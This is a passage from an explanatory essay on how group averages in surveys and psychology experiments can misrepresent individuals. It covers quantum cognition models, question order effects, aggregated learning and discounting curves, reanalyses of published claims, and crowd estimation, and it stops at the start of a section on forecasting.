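This proof assumes that the researcher knows nothing else about the respondents. If the sample is large, and 80% of younger people say "yes" but 20% of older people do, the respondents can't all be clones. Equal shares in the two age groups wouldn't show that they're all clones, though, because people who differ might be spread evenly across both groups.

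Random sampling also matters. In a fixed group of 100 people, the number of "yes" answers varies less when the members differ in their probability of saying "yes". If 50 always say "yes" and 50 never do, the count is 50 every time, whereas for 100 clones with a probability of 0.5 it typically varies by about 5 either way. But one survey gives only one count, and a count of 50 is possible in both groups. To see how much the count varies, the researcher would have to ask the same people again.

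### Asking everyone twice

Asking again can reveal the difference, provided that people answer afresh each time. Person *i* then says "yes" twice with probability *p*ᵢ², and the expected share of the group who do so is the average of these squares. Since the variance of a set of numbers is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean,

share saying "yes" twice = *m*² + Var(*p*)

where Var(*p*) is the variance of the individual probabilities. In a group of clones the variance is zero and the share is *m*². In any other group it is higher. Three groups that would each give 50% "yes" in an ordinary survey give quite different results when asked twice:

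| Group | "Yes" twice | One of each | "No" twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Half at 0.2, half at 0.8 | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| Half always "yes", half never | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In the middle row, each person's probability is 0.3 from the mean, so the variance is 0.09 and the share is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. In the last row, each probability is 0.5 from the mean, and the share is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

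A small sample may not be enough to rule out clones. With 100 clones at 0.5, chance would typically move the share saying "yes" twice by about 4 percentage points, so a result of 34% would be suggestive but not conclusive. With 400 people, the typical error falls to about 2 points, and 34% would be strong evidence against clones.

Two answers from each person show how much probabilities vary between people, but not which probabilities people have. Suppose 18% of a group always say "yes", 18% never do, and the remaining 64% have a probability of 0.5. The variance is again 0.09, so 34% would say "yes" twice, just as in the group split between 0.2 and 0.8. A third round wouldn't separate the two groups, because 26% of each would say "yes" all three times. A fourth round would, because 22% of this group would say "yes" every time, compared with 20.6% of the group split between 0.2 and 0.8.

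Learning one particular person's probability takes even more answers. With twenty fresh answers from someone whose probability is 0.5, the estimate would typically be off by about 11 percentage points.

### Memory

People usually remember their first answer. If everyone repeats it, the share saying "yes" twice is *m*, whatever the individual probabilities are. A group in which everyone has a 0.5 probability of saying "yes" would then produce 50%, the same as a group in which half always say "yes" and half never do.

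Partial memory can be just as misleading. If 36% of the clones repeat their first answer and the rest answer afresh, the share saying "yes" twice is 0.36 × 50% + 0.64 × 25% = 34%, the same as for people split between 0.2 and 0.8 who have no memory of the first round. A high share is therefore ambiguous. A share close to *m*² is better evidence for clones, because memory would have raised it.

*Quantum Cognition Beyond Hilbert Space I* (Aerts, Beltran and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a basic difference between psychology and physics. A physicist can use one measuring device many times or many devices once each and get the same statistics, because devices that measure the same quantity are statistically alike. A psychologist who asks many people once each can't assume that the people are statistically alike. Asking one person many times doesn't solve the problem, because earlier answers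 influence later ones.

After a short gap between rounds, clones can look heterogeneous because they remember their first answers and repeat them. A longer gap gives people time to forget, but some may also change their minds. If the probabilities in the second round are *p*′ᵢ, with mean *m*′, the share saying "yes" both times is *mm*′ + Cov(*p*, *p*′). The covariance measures how far people who had high probabilities in the first round still have them in the second. A long gap can therefore hide heterogeneity. In the group split between 0.2 and 0.8, if people's second probabilities were unrelated to their first, the covariance would be zero and the share would be 25%, as for clones.

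Such changes may not show up in the group statistic. Meier and Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, had around 1,400 people choose between earlier and later payments over two years. The aggregate pattern of choices didn't change, and individual choices were well correlated over time by the standards of earlier work, but some people's preferences were unstable. Wiegand, in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, found systematic variation within individuals, which suggests that such preferences may fluctuate even over fairly short periods.

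Researchers can avoid this problem by repeating the question after gaps of different lengths. If people are as likely to repeat their answers after a year as after a week, fading memory and changing opinions probably have little effect on how often they do so. Researchers can also replace the repeated question with an equivalent one, such as a choice between the same two kinds of gamble with slightly different prizes, and hide it among unrelated questions. The test then works only if each person has the same probability of "yes" for both versions.

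A researcher could also ask people how likely they are to give each answer. Aerts and colleagues see people's ability to make such estimates as a strong indication that each person has their own answer probabilities. But the estimates are judgements too, and some may be no more informative than the "fifty-fifty" answers of people who have no idea.

### A respondent with no memory

Aerts and colleagues describe the collective participant as a mind made up of *n* separate minds, one for each person in the group. Each time someone asks it the same question, it picks a different one of these minds to answer. Unlike a real respondent, it therefore has no memory of its earlier answers, and for up to *n* repetitions they don't influence its later ones.

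The collective participant is a poor description of the people in it because each of its answers comes from a different person. If 50 of 100 people always say "yes" and the other 50 never do, 50% of them would say "yes" twice. The collective participant would do so with a probability of only 50/100 × 49/99, or about 25%. It behaves much like one of 100 clones who each say "yes" with probability 0.5, although no one in the group behaves that way.

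### The claim about quantum probability

Aerts and colleagues work in quantum cognition, a field that models human judgement with the mathematics of quantum theory without supposing that brains are quantum computers. The Born rule, the central formula of that mathematics, turns the state of a system into probabilities for the outcomes of a measurement. It often fits survey data well, and Aerts and colleagues claim this is because averaging over many different ways of choosing gives approximately the Born rule, even if no individual follows it.

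*The GTR-model* (Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2015) sets out the mathematical model behind this claim. For a yes/no question, the model amounts to an elastic band stretched from −1 ("no") to +1 ("yes"), with a bead stuck to it at position *x*. The bead's position represents the state of the question, which is the same for every respondent. The band breaks at a random point, and the piece still holding the bead pulls it to one end. If the break is between −1 and *x*, the bead moves to +1 and the answer is "yes", so the probability of "yes" is the probability of a break in that interval.

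Respondents differ in where their bands tend to break. One person's band may break only near the "no" end, which makes "yes" certain unless the bead is also near that end. If a band is equally likely to break anywhere, the probability of "yes" is (1 + *x*)/2, which is the Born rule for two outcomes. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi prove that averaging over all conceivable ways of breaking gives the same probabilities as this uniform band.

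A real group, however, is not a sample of all conceivable ways of breaking. As more people answer, the share of "yes" answers approaches the mean of the population they come from, and that mean need not match the uniform band. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2015) accepts that the average can fail if the sample is too small or if some ways of choosing are missing from the group.

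For a single question, no result could contradict the Born rule, as they acknowledge, because the bead can be placed to fit any share of "yes" answers. If 60% say yes, the bead is at 0.2, and if 21% of a sample smoke, it is at −0.58. An ordinary mixture of different people explains the same shares without a band or a bead, and for smoking this is obviously the true explanation. So the Born rule adds nothing testable until people answer more than one question.

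### Two questions in a row

The order of two questions can change the answers, which is called a question order effect. In a 1997 poll, Gallup asked some Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then whether Al Gore was, and asked others about Gore first. The frequencies of answers differed between the two orders. Answering the first question may change how people see the second. Alternatively, the two orders may amount to different questions, which Aerts and colleagues illustrate with an old joke. A novice who asks whether he may smoke while he prays is severely reprimanded, but one who asks whether he may pray while he smokes is praised for his devotion.

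If each person had a fixed probability for each of two questions and answered them independently, the order of the questions would make no difference, however much people differed. An order effect therefore shows that at least some people's answers depend on what came before. It doesn't show whether respondents are identical, since the first question could change everyone's probabilities in the same way.

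A mixture of people who react to question order can reproduce any order effect, which makes it hard to refute. For instance, some might say "yes" about Clinton only if they have just answered about Gore, and others only if they have not. The quantum rule, however, predicts without any adjustable numbers that the share of people who say "yes" to one question and "no" to the other must be the same in both orders. This prediction is known as the QQ equality.

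This follows from the bead's starting position. Under the Born rule, someone who has just said "yes" to one question starts the other with the bead at some position *c*, which measures how closely the two questions are related. The chance of a second "yes" is then (1 + *c*)/2. Someone who has just said "no" starts with the bead at −*c*, and the chance of a second "no" is also (1 + *c*)/2. So in either order, the two answers match with probability (1 + *c*)/2, and the share of mixed answers is (1 − *c*)/2.

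In the Clinton and Gore data, the share of mixed answers differed between the two orders by only 0.32 percentage points. It differed by 15 points in a similar experiment about the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson, in which the interviewers also gave some background information. With 1,000 people answering in each order, chance alone would typically produce a difference of one or two points, so the 0.32-point difference is not good evidence against the simple quantum rule, although Aerts and colleagues regard it as strictly a violation. The 15-point difference is a problem for the rule.

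A defender of the quantum approach can reply that the background information changed people's view of the questions before they answered, and add that change to the model. But Aerts and colleagues show that the difference between the two orders could then take any value, so the QQ equality would no longer test the model.

Other critics doubt that passing the test means much. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues, whose argument Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi report, derived further equations that the simple version of the quantum model must satisfy and found that most existing data sets violate them. One such equation follows from the bead's symmetry and requires that people who say "yes" about Clinton be as likely to say "yes" about Gore as people who say "no" about Clinton are to say "no" about Gore. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi calculated that the Clinton and Gore data depart from this condition by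 29% of the largest possible amount. They conclude that these data satisfy the QQ equality almost by coincidence, because two effects that should each be zero nearly cancel out.

Quantum models with extra dimensions might still fit. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues answer that the extra dimensions are ad hoc unless they can be justified. The same objection applies to Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi's preferred alternative, in which bands may break unevenly. It fits the Clinton and Gore data exactly but still has a parameter left over, so the exact fit is a weak test of the model.

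Repeated answers cause a separate difficulty. Someone who says that Clinton is honest, then answers about Gore, and then answers about Clinton again will probably give the same answer as before. Khrennikov and colleagues proved that the standard quantum formalism can't combine this kind of repetition with an order effect for the same two questions. In that formalism, the first answer is sure to be repeated only if the order of the questions doesn't matter. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi avoid this problem by letting each answer change the band, so that it can no longer break where it would reverse an earlier answer. A simpler explanation, which needs no quantum model, is that people remember their answers. In 2016, however, Aerts, Beltran and colleagues wrote that repetition after an intervening question still lacked clear experimental confirmation.

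Aerts and colleagues themselves provide the strongest evidence that the quantum rule can't describe groups in general, using an example with only two people, here called Ada and Ben. Ada's band breaks only in the "no" half, with equal probability at every point, and Ben's breaks only in the "yes" half. On any single question, their average follows the Born rule exactly. Suppose both start out certain to say "yes" to question A, and the questions are related so that *c* is 0.5.

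Ada always says "yes" to both questions, because her bead is never on the part of the band that breaks. If Ben answers A first, he always says "yes" to A and then says "yes" to B half the time, so his answers match 50% of the time. If he answers B first, he says "yes" half the time, and half of those times he also says "yes" to A. The other half of the time he says "no" to B, which puts his bead in the "no" half for A, so he is certain to say "no" to A as well. His answers therefore match 25% + 50% = 75% of the time.

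Averaged over the two people, the answers to A and B match 75% of the time when A comes first and 87.5% when B comes first. The quantum rule requires these percentages to be equal. For other values of *c* between 0 and 1, the gap is (1 − *c*)²/2, so it is zero only when *c* = 1 and the two questions are effectively the same.

The example works because Ada and Ben have different probabilities. The probability of a pair of answers is found by multiplying one person's own probabilities, and the average of these products generally differs from the product of the averages. The repeated-answer test relies on the same fact, which also explains how a linear pool can create dependence between events that every member considers independent. This is a property of ordinary mixtures, so the quantum rule fails here just because people differ.

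To show an order effect, the collective participant also has to use the same mind for both questions in a pair and switch only between pairs. If it used a different mind for each question, the first answer couldn't affect the second. Aerts and colleagues concede that this requirement makes the collective participant a much more artificial construct.

### Groups that seem to follow a different theory

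The same mistake can lead researchers to accept the wrong theory of how individuals decide. Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2021), in *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences*, warn that people who all satisfy one theory may behave as a group as if they satisfied a competing one. Larger samples and replications don't correct this mistake, because the group really does show the misleading pattern.

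In the exponential theory of patience, a person discounts future money by the same percentage for every year of delay. In the hyperbolic theory, the percentage is high for the first year and lower for later ones. Suppose everyone in a group is exponential, but half discount by 10% a year and half by 50%. The average value they put on £100 falls by 30% over the first year of delay (from £100 to £70), but by only 10% when the delay grows from ten years to eleven (from £17.48 to £15.71). The average looks hyperbolic because the impatient half values distant money at almost nothing, so nearly all of the remaining value comes from the patient half.

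*Decreasing impatience* (2021) proves, much more generally, that exponential discounters can reproduce any pattern of decreasing impatience when they are combined the way a pari-mutuel betting pool combines bets. An average that looks hyperbolic is therefore no evidence that any individual discounts hyperbolically.

Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example from an experiment by Clithero, in which participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. According to a standard theory, the more a person likes one snack than another, the more consistently they choose the one they like more. If the figures described one typical person, that person would like KitKat much more than M&M's and M&M's slightly more than fruit snacks, so they should choose KitKat over fruit snacks more than 84% of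 the time.

One explanation for the much lower figure of 61% is that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, so people choose between them less consistently. But Si shows that four kinds of people who never waver would produce the same three percentages:

| Order of preference | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
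| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Of these people, 84% (58% + 23% + 3%) prefer KitKat to M&M's, 58% prefer M&M's to fruit snacks, and 61% (58% + 3%) prefer KitKat to fruit snacks. Each person fits the standard theory perfectly and finds nothing hard to compare. The example therefore removes the reason for inferring that the actual participants found the comparison difficult, though it doesn't prove that they were like the people in the example. Using the snack data and a second data set on judgements of image similarity, Si found that differences between people explained the group's choices better than difficulty of comparison did.

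A group can even have preferences that would be irrational in any individual. Suppose that a third of a group ranks three options A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each person's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. *Condorcet Cycles, Contextuality, and the Emergence of Quantum-like Collective States* calls it one of the most striking examples of emergence in collective decision-making, but counting the three rankings is enough to explain it.

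But differences between people can't explain every pattern of group choices. Si considers a group that chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. If everyone had a fixed ranking, 40% of them would prefer C to A. Each of those people would also have to prefer B to A or C to B, since otherwise their ranking would put A above C. But only 10% prefer B to A and 10% prefer C to B, so at most 20% of the group could prefer C to A. Si proves that individuals who choose at random can't explain these percentages either, as long as they satisfy the standard theory. Group percentages alone can therefore sometimes rule out an explanation when questions are connected, but the percentage for a single question never can.

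Researchers still disagree about particular cases. Chen and colleagues cite a 2016 exchange in which Davis-Stober and colleagues suggested that some reported violations of rationality might be artefacts of aggregation. Tsetsos and colleagues, who had reported the violations, replied that those in their experiment were not artefacts. Settling such a dispute requires data on each participant's choices, preferably many per participant.

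The problem gets worse as theories describe more features of the typical person. Psychologists often say that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, avoid risk when they stand to gain, seek it when they stand to lose, and give too much weight to small probabilities. Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang, in *Are You an Exception to Your Favorite Theory?*, argue that the chance that a given person has all the traits on such a list may be extremely small. If 70% of people had each of these four traits, and the traits were unrelated, only 24% would have all four. If the traits tended to exclude one another, there might be nobody with all four.

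## Controlled experiments: group patterns that few or no participants show

Suppose ten people are learning to translate a foreign word. Each always gets it wrong until they learn it, then always gets it right. If one person learns it on each of ten trials, the group's average score rises by ten percentage points per trial. This looks like steady improvement, but each person learned the word all at once. Experimenters can often check for this by recording many answers from each person and comparing them with the average.

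### Averaged curves

A group curve can also mislead when all the participants are identical. Suppose everyone who hasn't yet learned the word has a 20% chance of learning it on each trial, and nobody forgets it. In a large group, about 20% of people will be right on the first trial, 36% on the second, 49% on the third and 89% on the tenth. The proportion on trial *n* is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which climbs quickly and then levels off. This curve correctly gives each person's probability of having learned the word by a given trial, but nobody's progress follows it, because each person goes from not knowing the word to knowing it in a single trial.

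Gradual learners could produce the same curve if each person's chance of a correct answer rose from 20% to 36% to 49%, independently of their earlier answers. The experimenter can tell the two groups apart only by following the same people from one trial to the next. Among those who are right on the second trial, all of the sudden learners but only 49% of the gradual learners are right on the third.

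*On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models* (Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch, 2024) traces this debate to the 1950s, when psychologists including Sidman (1952) and Estes (1956) studied which laws of individual behaviour also hold for averages. The average of several straight lines is also a straight line. For example, the time people need to check whether an item is among those they are holding in short-term memory grows by about the same amount for each extra item. If one person takes 400 milliseconds plus 20 per item, and another takes 400 plus 60, their average is 400 plus 40 per item, which is a straight line with a slope that neither person has.

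If everyone's line is straight, the average is straight, but a straight average doesn't show that anyone's line is. The ten sudden learners at the start of this section had a straight average, though none of them had a straight line.

Averaging exponential curves with different rates doesn't produce another exponential curve, which is why the average of the exponential discounters looked hyperbolic. The same would happen with two learners whose errors fall by 10% and 50% per trial. Averaging the logarithms of their errors preserves the exponential shape, because the geometric mean of the two learners' errors falls by 33% on every trial. As with pooled probabilities, the result depends on the scale used for averaging.

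Averages can also mislead when a task has several steps. One model that Erdfelder and colleagues study describes how people recall pairs of related words, such as "chair" and "table". A person stores the pair as a unit with probability *c* and later retrieves it with probability *r*, so the chance of doing both is *cr*. If people who are good at storing are also good at retrieving, multiplying the group's average *c* by its average *r* underestimates the group's average *cr*, just as multiplying the pooled probabilities of A and B gave too low a figure.

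Group data can still be useful for such models. In simulations, Erdfelder and colleagues found that estimates from pooled answers are trustworthy under fairly general conditions. They also note that separate estimates for each person are often unreliable and biased when each person gives very few answers.

### Claims about "people"

In the survey by McManus and colleagues on what readers take "people judged" to mean, half of the respondents read about a simple comparison and half about a more complicated pattern. Among laypeople, 81% thought the simple claim referred to more than half of the experiment's participants, and 88% thought the complicated one did. Among researchers, the figures were 73% and 80%. The average estimates of this share were between 61% and 69%, so respondents generally took "people" to mean most participants but not all.

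Respondents also said what share of participants would have to fit a claim for it to support a general theory of how individual minds work. For the simple claim, 93% of laypeople and 80% of researchers said it would have to be more than half. For the complicated claim, 92% of laypeople and 90% of researchers said so. Only seventeen of the researchers pointed out in a comment box that averages can't establish what share of participants fit a claim.

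McManus and colleagues then reanalysed open data from recent papers, looking for claims that failed this majority standard. They counted a participant as fitting a claim if all the relevant differences between that person's responses went in the claimed direction, even by a single point on the scale. In the ten papers they report, between 3% and 50% of participants fitted. These are some of the claims:

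| Claim about the average | Participants who fitted it |
|---|---|
| Helping a distant person is less acceptable the closer the helper is to whoever goes without help | 3 of 97 (3%), and 30 of 397 (8%) in another experiment |
| A beard makes anger, but not happiness, quicker and easier to recognise | 29 of 219 (13%) |
| Helping a stranger is morally better than helping a relative, but choosing the stranger over the relative is worse | 62 of 203 (31%), and 59 of 203 (29%) in another experiment |
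| People who react to an accusation with anger or silence seem guiltier than those who stay calm | 52 of 136 (38%) |
| Jokes about a gender are more acceptable from someone of that gender | 31 of 70 (45%) |

The researchers were looking for failures, so the table can't show how common the problem is. The 3% should also be compared with chance, since the claim ranks four cases and someone ranking them at random would produce the same order about 4% of the time. Even the original paper's averages did not fully support the order stated in the claim.

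The claim about strangers and relatives comes from the team's earlier research. On average, participants rated helping a stranger as morally better than helping a cousin. When the helper had to choose between the two, they rated choosing the stranger as worse than choosing the cousin. The first difference appeared in 51% of participants and the second in 55%, but only about 30% showed both. If the two differences were unrelated, 28% would show both (51% × 55%), so a claim that combines two patterns, each found in a small majority, can easily describe only a minority.

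The usual statistical test for the whole pattern doesn't detect this. It checks whether the stranger's advantage over the cousin is larger, on average, when the helper has no choice. The advantage was larger for more than 60% of participants, but many of them didn't fit the claim. For instance, someone who slightly prefers helping the cousin when the helper has no choice, and strongly prefers it when the helper has one, adds to the evidence for the pattern while contradicting half of it.

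One defence of the published claim is that it describes the most common pattern. The next most common fitted only about 13% of participants, so the claimed pattern is still the best guess for a new participant. McManus and colleagues accept this, but they think that most psychologists want general laws of the mind, and that 30% of participants is too few to support one.

McManus and colleagues use three simulated data sets of 100 people each to show that a set of group effects can even fit nobody. Suppose, more simply, that 100 people rate how much more they like soup than salad. Half prefer soup by 4 points at lunch and have no preference at dinner. The other half have no preference at lunch and prefer soup by 2 points at dinner. On average, the group prefers soup by 2 points at lunch and by 1 point at dinner. A researcher could report that people prefer soup at both meals, and more strongly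 at lunch, and all three effects would be statistically significant, but nobody prefers soup at both meals. McManus and colleagues don't know of a real data set in which the claimed pattern fits no one.

Careless or confused ratings might explain some of the low percentages. For example, a participant who gives the first case the highest possible rating has no room to rate a later one higher. McManus and colleagues ran four experiments on the stranger and cousin judgements, each testing a change that should have reduced such noise:

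| Change | Participants | Fitted the claim without the change | Fitted the claim with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with the scale, and feedback on how most others use it | 1,247 | 24% | 27% |
| Seeing all the cases before rating any | 1,237 | 24% | 19% |
| Keeping other details of the stories the same | 1,279 | 24% | 17% |
| Being allowed to opt out of using the scale | 1,437 | 22% | 23% |

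The group averages showed the original pattern each time. Two of the changes slightly raised the share of participants who fitted it, by amounts chance could produce, and the other two lowered that share.

These results rule out only four specific sources of noise, in one kind of moral judgement. Someone who answered at random and never gave two equal ratings would fit the claim 25% of the time, so shares of 17% to 27% are not good evidence of stable differences between people. McManus and colleagues acknowledge that with only one or a few ratings per person in each condition, the true shares could be much higher or lower. They recommend collecting many ratings from each person, testing each person separately for the effect, and then estimating what share of the population shows it.

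If each participant sees only one condition, researchers can't count how many participants fit a claim that compares conditions. Birnbaum (1999) asked people to rate how large a number is on a ten-point scale, and those who rated 9 gave higher ratings on average than those who rated 221. People probably compared 221 with other three-digit numbers, and 9 with much smaller ones. By the usual conventions, a researcher could report that people judge 9 to be larger than 221, which presumably none of them believed.

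### Predicting from a single number

Researchers have disputed whether good group answers to everyday prediction questions reflect what individuals know. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how much a film that had taken $10 million so far would earn in total, or how long an 18-year-old man would live.

They compared the answers with an ideal calculation based on Bayes' rule. The probability of a particular total, given the amount so far, is proportional to

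(probability of the amount so far, given that total) × (probability of that total)

For the first factor, they assumed that someone is equally likely to come across a film at any point in its earnings. This factor is then 1/total for any total at least as large as the amount so far, and zero for smaller totals. The second factor, called the prior, came from real data on films, life spans and so on. The ideal answer is the median of the resulting distribution.

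The ideal answer takes a different form for each subject. Film earnings roughly follow a power law, with many modest totals and a few enormous ones, so the prior is proportional to total^(−*γ*) for some positive number *γ*. A film that has earned *t* so far then has a probability of (*t*/*x*)^*γ* of finishing above *x*. That probability is one half when *x* = 2^(1/*γ*) × *t*, so the ideal answer is a fixed multiple of *t*, about 1.5 for real films. For a film that has earned $40 million, it is about $60 million. Life spans are roughly normal, with a mean of 75 years, so the ideal answer is about 75 for any young man and a few years more than his current age for an old one. For a pharaoh's reign, it is the length so far plus about six and a half years.

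The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the ideal ones for film earnings, film lengths, poem lengths, life spans and terms in the US House of Representatives. They were close for cake baking times. For pharaohs' reigns, the medians had the right form but were too high, apparently because students overestimated how long a typical reign lasted.

Each student answered only one question per topic, based on one of five starting numbers, so the answers for each number came from different students. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had roughly 25 to 40 usable answers per number. The resulting curve shows how the group's median changed with the starting number, but not how any one student's predictions would have changed.

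In a reply with the same main title, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) argued that people who each remember only a few cases could produce the same medians. In their model, a person recalls perhaps two examples and answers with the smallest one above the number in the question. Someone who remembers relatives dying at 70 and 89 would predict that a 50-year-old will die at 70 and an 80-year-old at 89. If no remembered example is large enough, the person adds some percentage to the number in the question.

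Below age 89, that person's predictions have only two values, with a jump at 70, much like the scores of the sudden learners. Other people remember other relatives, so their predictions jump at different ages, and the group's medians can form a smooth curve. A group whose members each know only two life spans would then seem to know the whole distribution.

Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, acknowledge that this model fitted the medians even more closely than the ideal calculation did. To choose between the two, they questioned the same 35 people repeatedly. Each person made 20 linked predictions on each of eight topics, with all 160 questions in random order. After the first question on a topic, a computer picked each starting number at random between zero and the person's previous answer on that topic. Someone who predicted that a man would die at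 80 might later be asked to predict the life span of a man of 33.

A person with only two fixed memories would eventually give the same answer every time. Someone who remembers 70 and 89 might answer 89 at first, but sooner or later the computer will pick an age of 70 or below, and the answer will be 70. After that, every question will be about someone no older than 70, so the answer will always be 70. In simulations covering six topics, Lewandowsky and colleagues found that after ten questions, 77% of such people would be giving a constant answer about film earnings, compared with at least 94% for each of the other five topics.

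Someone who knows the whole distribution would keep giving varied answers if they drew each one at random using the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. Griffiths and Kalish had proved earlier that the frequencies of such answers approach that person's prior over a long chain, whatever number the chain starts from. A chain of questions can therefore show what a person believed before seeing any number.

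The results went against the two-memory model. Within four questions, people's answers no longer depended on the first number, and Lewandowsky and colleagues report that people did not behave as fixed memories would require. They also compared the last ten answers in each chain, pooled across participants, with each model's predictions. The average discrepancy was 11.1 for the Bayesian model and 30.1 for the two-memory model. Most of that gap comes from film earnings. Without them, the averages are 6.4 and 11.1 respectively, and the two-memory model is slightly closer for poems and life spans.

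This is strong evidence against the idea that people use the same two memories every time. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they recall two new examples for each question, since people who did that wouldn't get stuck either. But someone who can keep recalling new examples knows far more than two cases, so the claim that individuals know very little would still be wrong.

The pooled answers are also a group statistic, so they reveal less about individuals. If each chain approaches one person's prior, the pooled answers approach the linear pool of all 35 priors. That pool could match the real distribution even if no participant's prior did, for example if some people believed that nearly all films earn little and others that nearly all earn a lot. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning*, most work with this method assumes that learners share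 biases, and what happens when they differ is still an open question.

### Many estimates from one person

Asking people the same question repeatedly can also show how much of a group's spread comes from each person's own inconsistency. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, showed 63 people displays of 50 to 100 asterisks for two seconds each and asked how many there were. Each person saw each of six quantities ten times, arranged differently each time, so remembering an earlier answer was little help. In a second experiment, another 62 people first did twelve practice rounds in which they learned the correct number after each guess.

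They then averaged estimates in two ways, either across one person's repeated answers or across different people's first answers. The average squared error of a mean of *t* estimates was close to *a*/*t* + *b*. The first part comes from variation between estimates and shrinks as more are averaged. The second part is the squared error that would remain with an unlimited number of estimates. Taking square roots gives typical errors as a percentage of the true number:

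| | One estimate | Unlimited estimates from one person | Unlimited estimates from different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | about 38% | 30% | 21% |
| After practice | about 16% | 14% | 5% |

After practice, averaging one person's estimates had no detectable benefit, because each person repeated nearly the same answer. Averaging across people still helped a great deal.

If all participants had the same persistent errors, the last two columns would be equal, because averaging across people can't remove a shared error. They differ, so people had their own persistent errors, some too high and some too low. By the same algebra that splits a linear pool's variance, the average of people's squared persistent errors equals the squared error of the group's mean plus the variance of the persistent errors. Before practice, the squared errors were about 0.09 for individuals and 0.045 for the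 group, so averaging cancelled about half of the individual figure. After practice, they were 0.021 and 0.003, so averaging cancelled about six sevenths.

The practised participants were therefore more accurate and more consistent, but a larger share of their remaining error was specific to each person. Their average was typically within about 5% of the truth, while a typical participant would have stayed about 14% off however many times they answered. Twelve practice rounds are too few to make anyone an expert, but the result suggests that people can answer consistently and still be wrong or disagree with each other.

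Memory is harder to avoid with ordinary factual questions. Fiechter and Kornell describe an experiment by Vul and Pashler (2008), who asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them again without warning. The average of a person's two answers was more accurate than either answer alone, especially after a gap of three weeks, because the second answer then repeats less of the first one's error.

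### Clusters and outliers

When participants have each made many choices, researchers can group those who chose in similar ways. In the Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging*, the psychologist Richard Morey describes a study of this kind by Liew and colleagues. Among other things, the study examined the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more attractive when a more extreme alternative makes it the middle choice. Someone undecided between a small, expensive phone and a large, cheap one may lean towards the small one after seeing an even smaller, much more expensive phone.

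Liew and colleagues asked participants to decide which of three suspects was guilty, given the strength of two eyewitnesses' testimony against each. Overall, participants chose the three suspects about equally often, which suggests no compromise effect. But a statistical method sorted participants into six clusters, none of which resembled the average. One cluster strongly favoured the compromise suspect, another favoured one of the extreme suspects, and the remaining four favoured the other extreme suspect.

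A theory of choice that explained the equal split would therefore explain a pattern that no cluster showed. Morey complains more broadly that researchers judge theories of decision-making by whether they reproduce such averages, which can replicate reliably and still be meaningless. However, the figures for each cluster are also averages, so a person in the compromise cluster may not match its average exactly.

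In *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025) tested whether their participants were all alike. IIA, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the rule that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. Participants looked at a picture of a food and chose the most similar of three or four others, and their choices broke the rule. In one question, adding a strawberry to the options led more people to choose a kiwi over a raspberry, while adding a pear had the opposite effect.

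One explanation is that the other options change how people judge similarity. Another is that the group is a mixture of people who each follow the rule but have different tastes. Corrêa and colleagues give an example of such a mixture:

| | Choosing between A, B and C | Choosing between A, B and D |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 40%, 60%, 0% | 20%, 30%, 50% |
| Second group | 9%, 1%, 90% | 90%, 10%, 0% |
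| Equal mixture | 24.5%, 30.5%, 45% | 55%, 20%, 25% |

The odds of A against B are 2 to 3 in the first group and 9 to 1 in the second, whatever the third option is. In the mixture, A is less popular than B when the third option is C, but almost three times as popular as B when it is D.

To rule out this explanation, they took 148 participants, each of whom had answered 20 out of 100 questions with four options. They scored how unusual each participant's answers were by adding up −log(*p*) over the 20 answers, where *p* is the share of participants who chose the same option. They then compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores with the gaps in many simulated groups of clones. About 3% of the simulated groups had a gap as large as the real one (p-value 0.0315), so the test rejected the hypothesis that all 148 were alike. After they removed one participant with very unusual answers,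 the figure rose to 27%, and the test no longer rejected the hypothesis.

Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the population is fairly homogeneous and that the other options probably changed people's judgements. But failing to reject a hypothesis is weak evidence for it, particularly with this test. Suppose a group answers twenty yes/no questions and splits evenly on each one. Every answer then has a *p* of 0.5, so everyone gets the same score and the gap is zero. This would happen whether the group consisted of identical people answering at random or two camps that always gave opposite answers. The test is good at finding one person who gives rare answers, but it can miss a group divided in half.

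The real test has four options and uneven shares, so it isn't quite as blind as that, but it still ignores which people agree with one another. Some participants may match foods by colour and others by ingredients, and those who match by colour on one question would probably do so on the next. Looking for such links would be a better test, because two clones who agreed on one question would be no more likely than any other two to agree on another.

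## Scored forecasts: when the group should be more confident than its average member

If two people agree but have relied on different evidence, the group should be more confident than either of them. Forecasting tournaments can test this because, once the outcome is known, the organisers can score each person's probability and any combination of those probabilities.

### Shared and separate evidence

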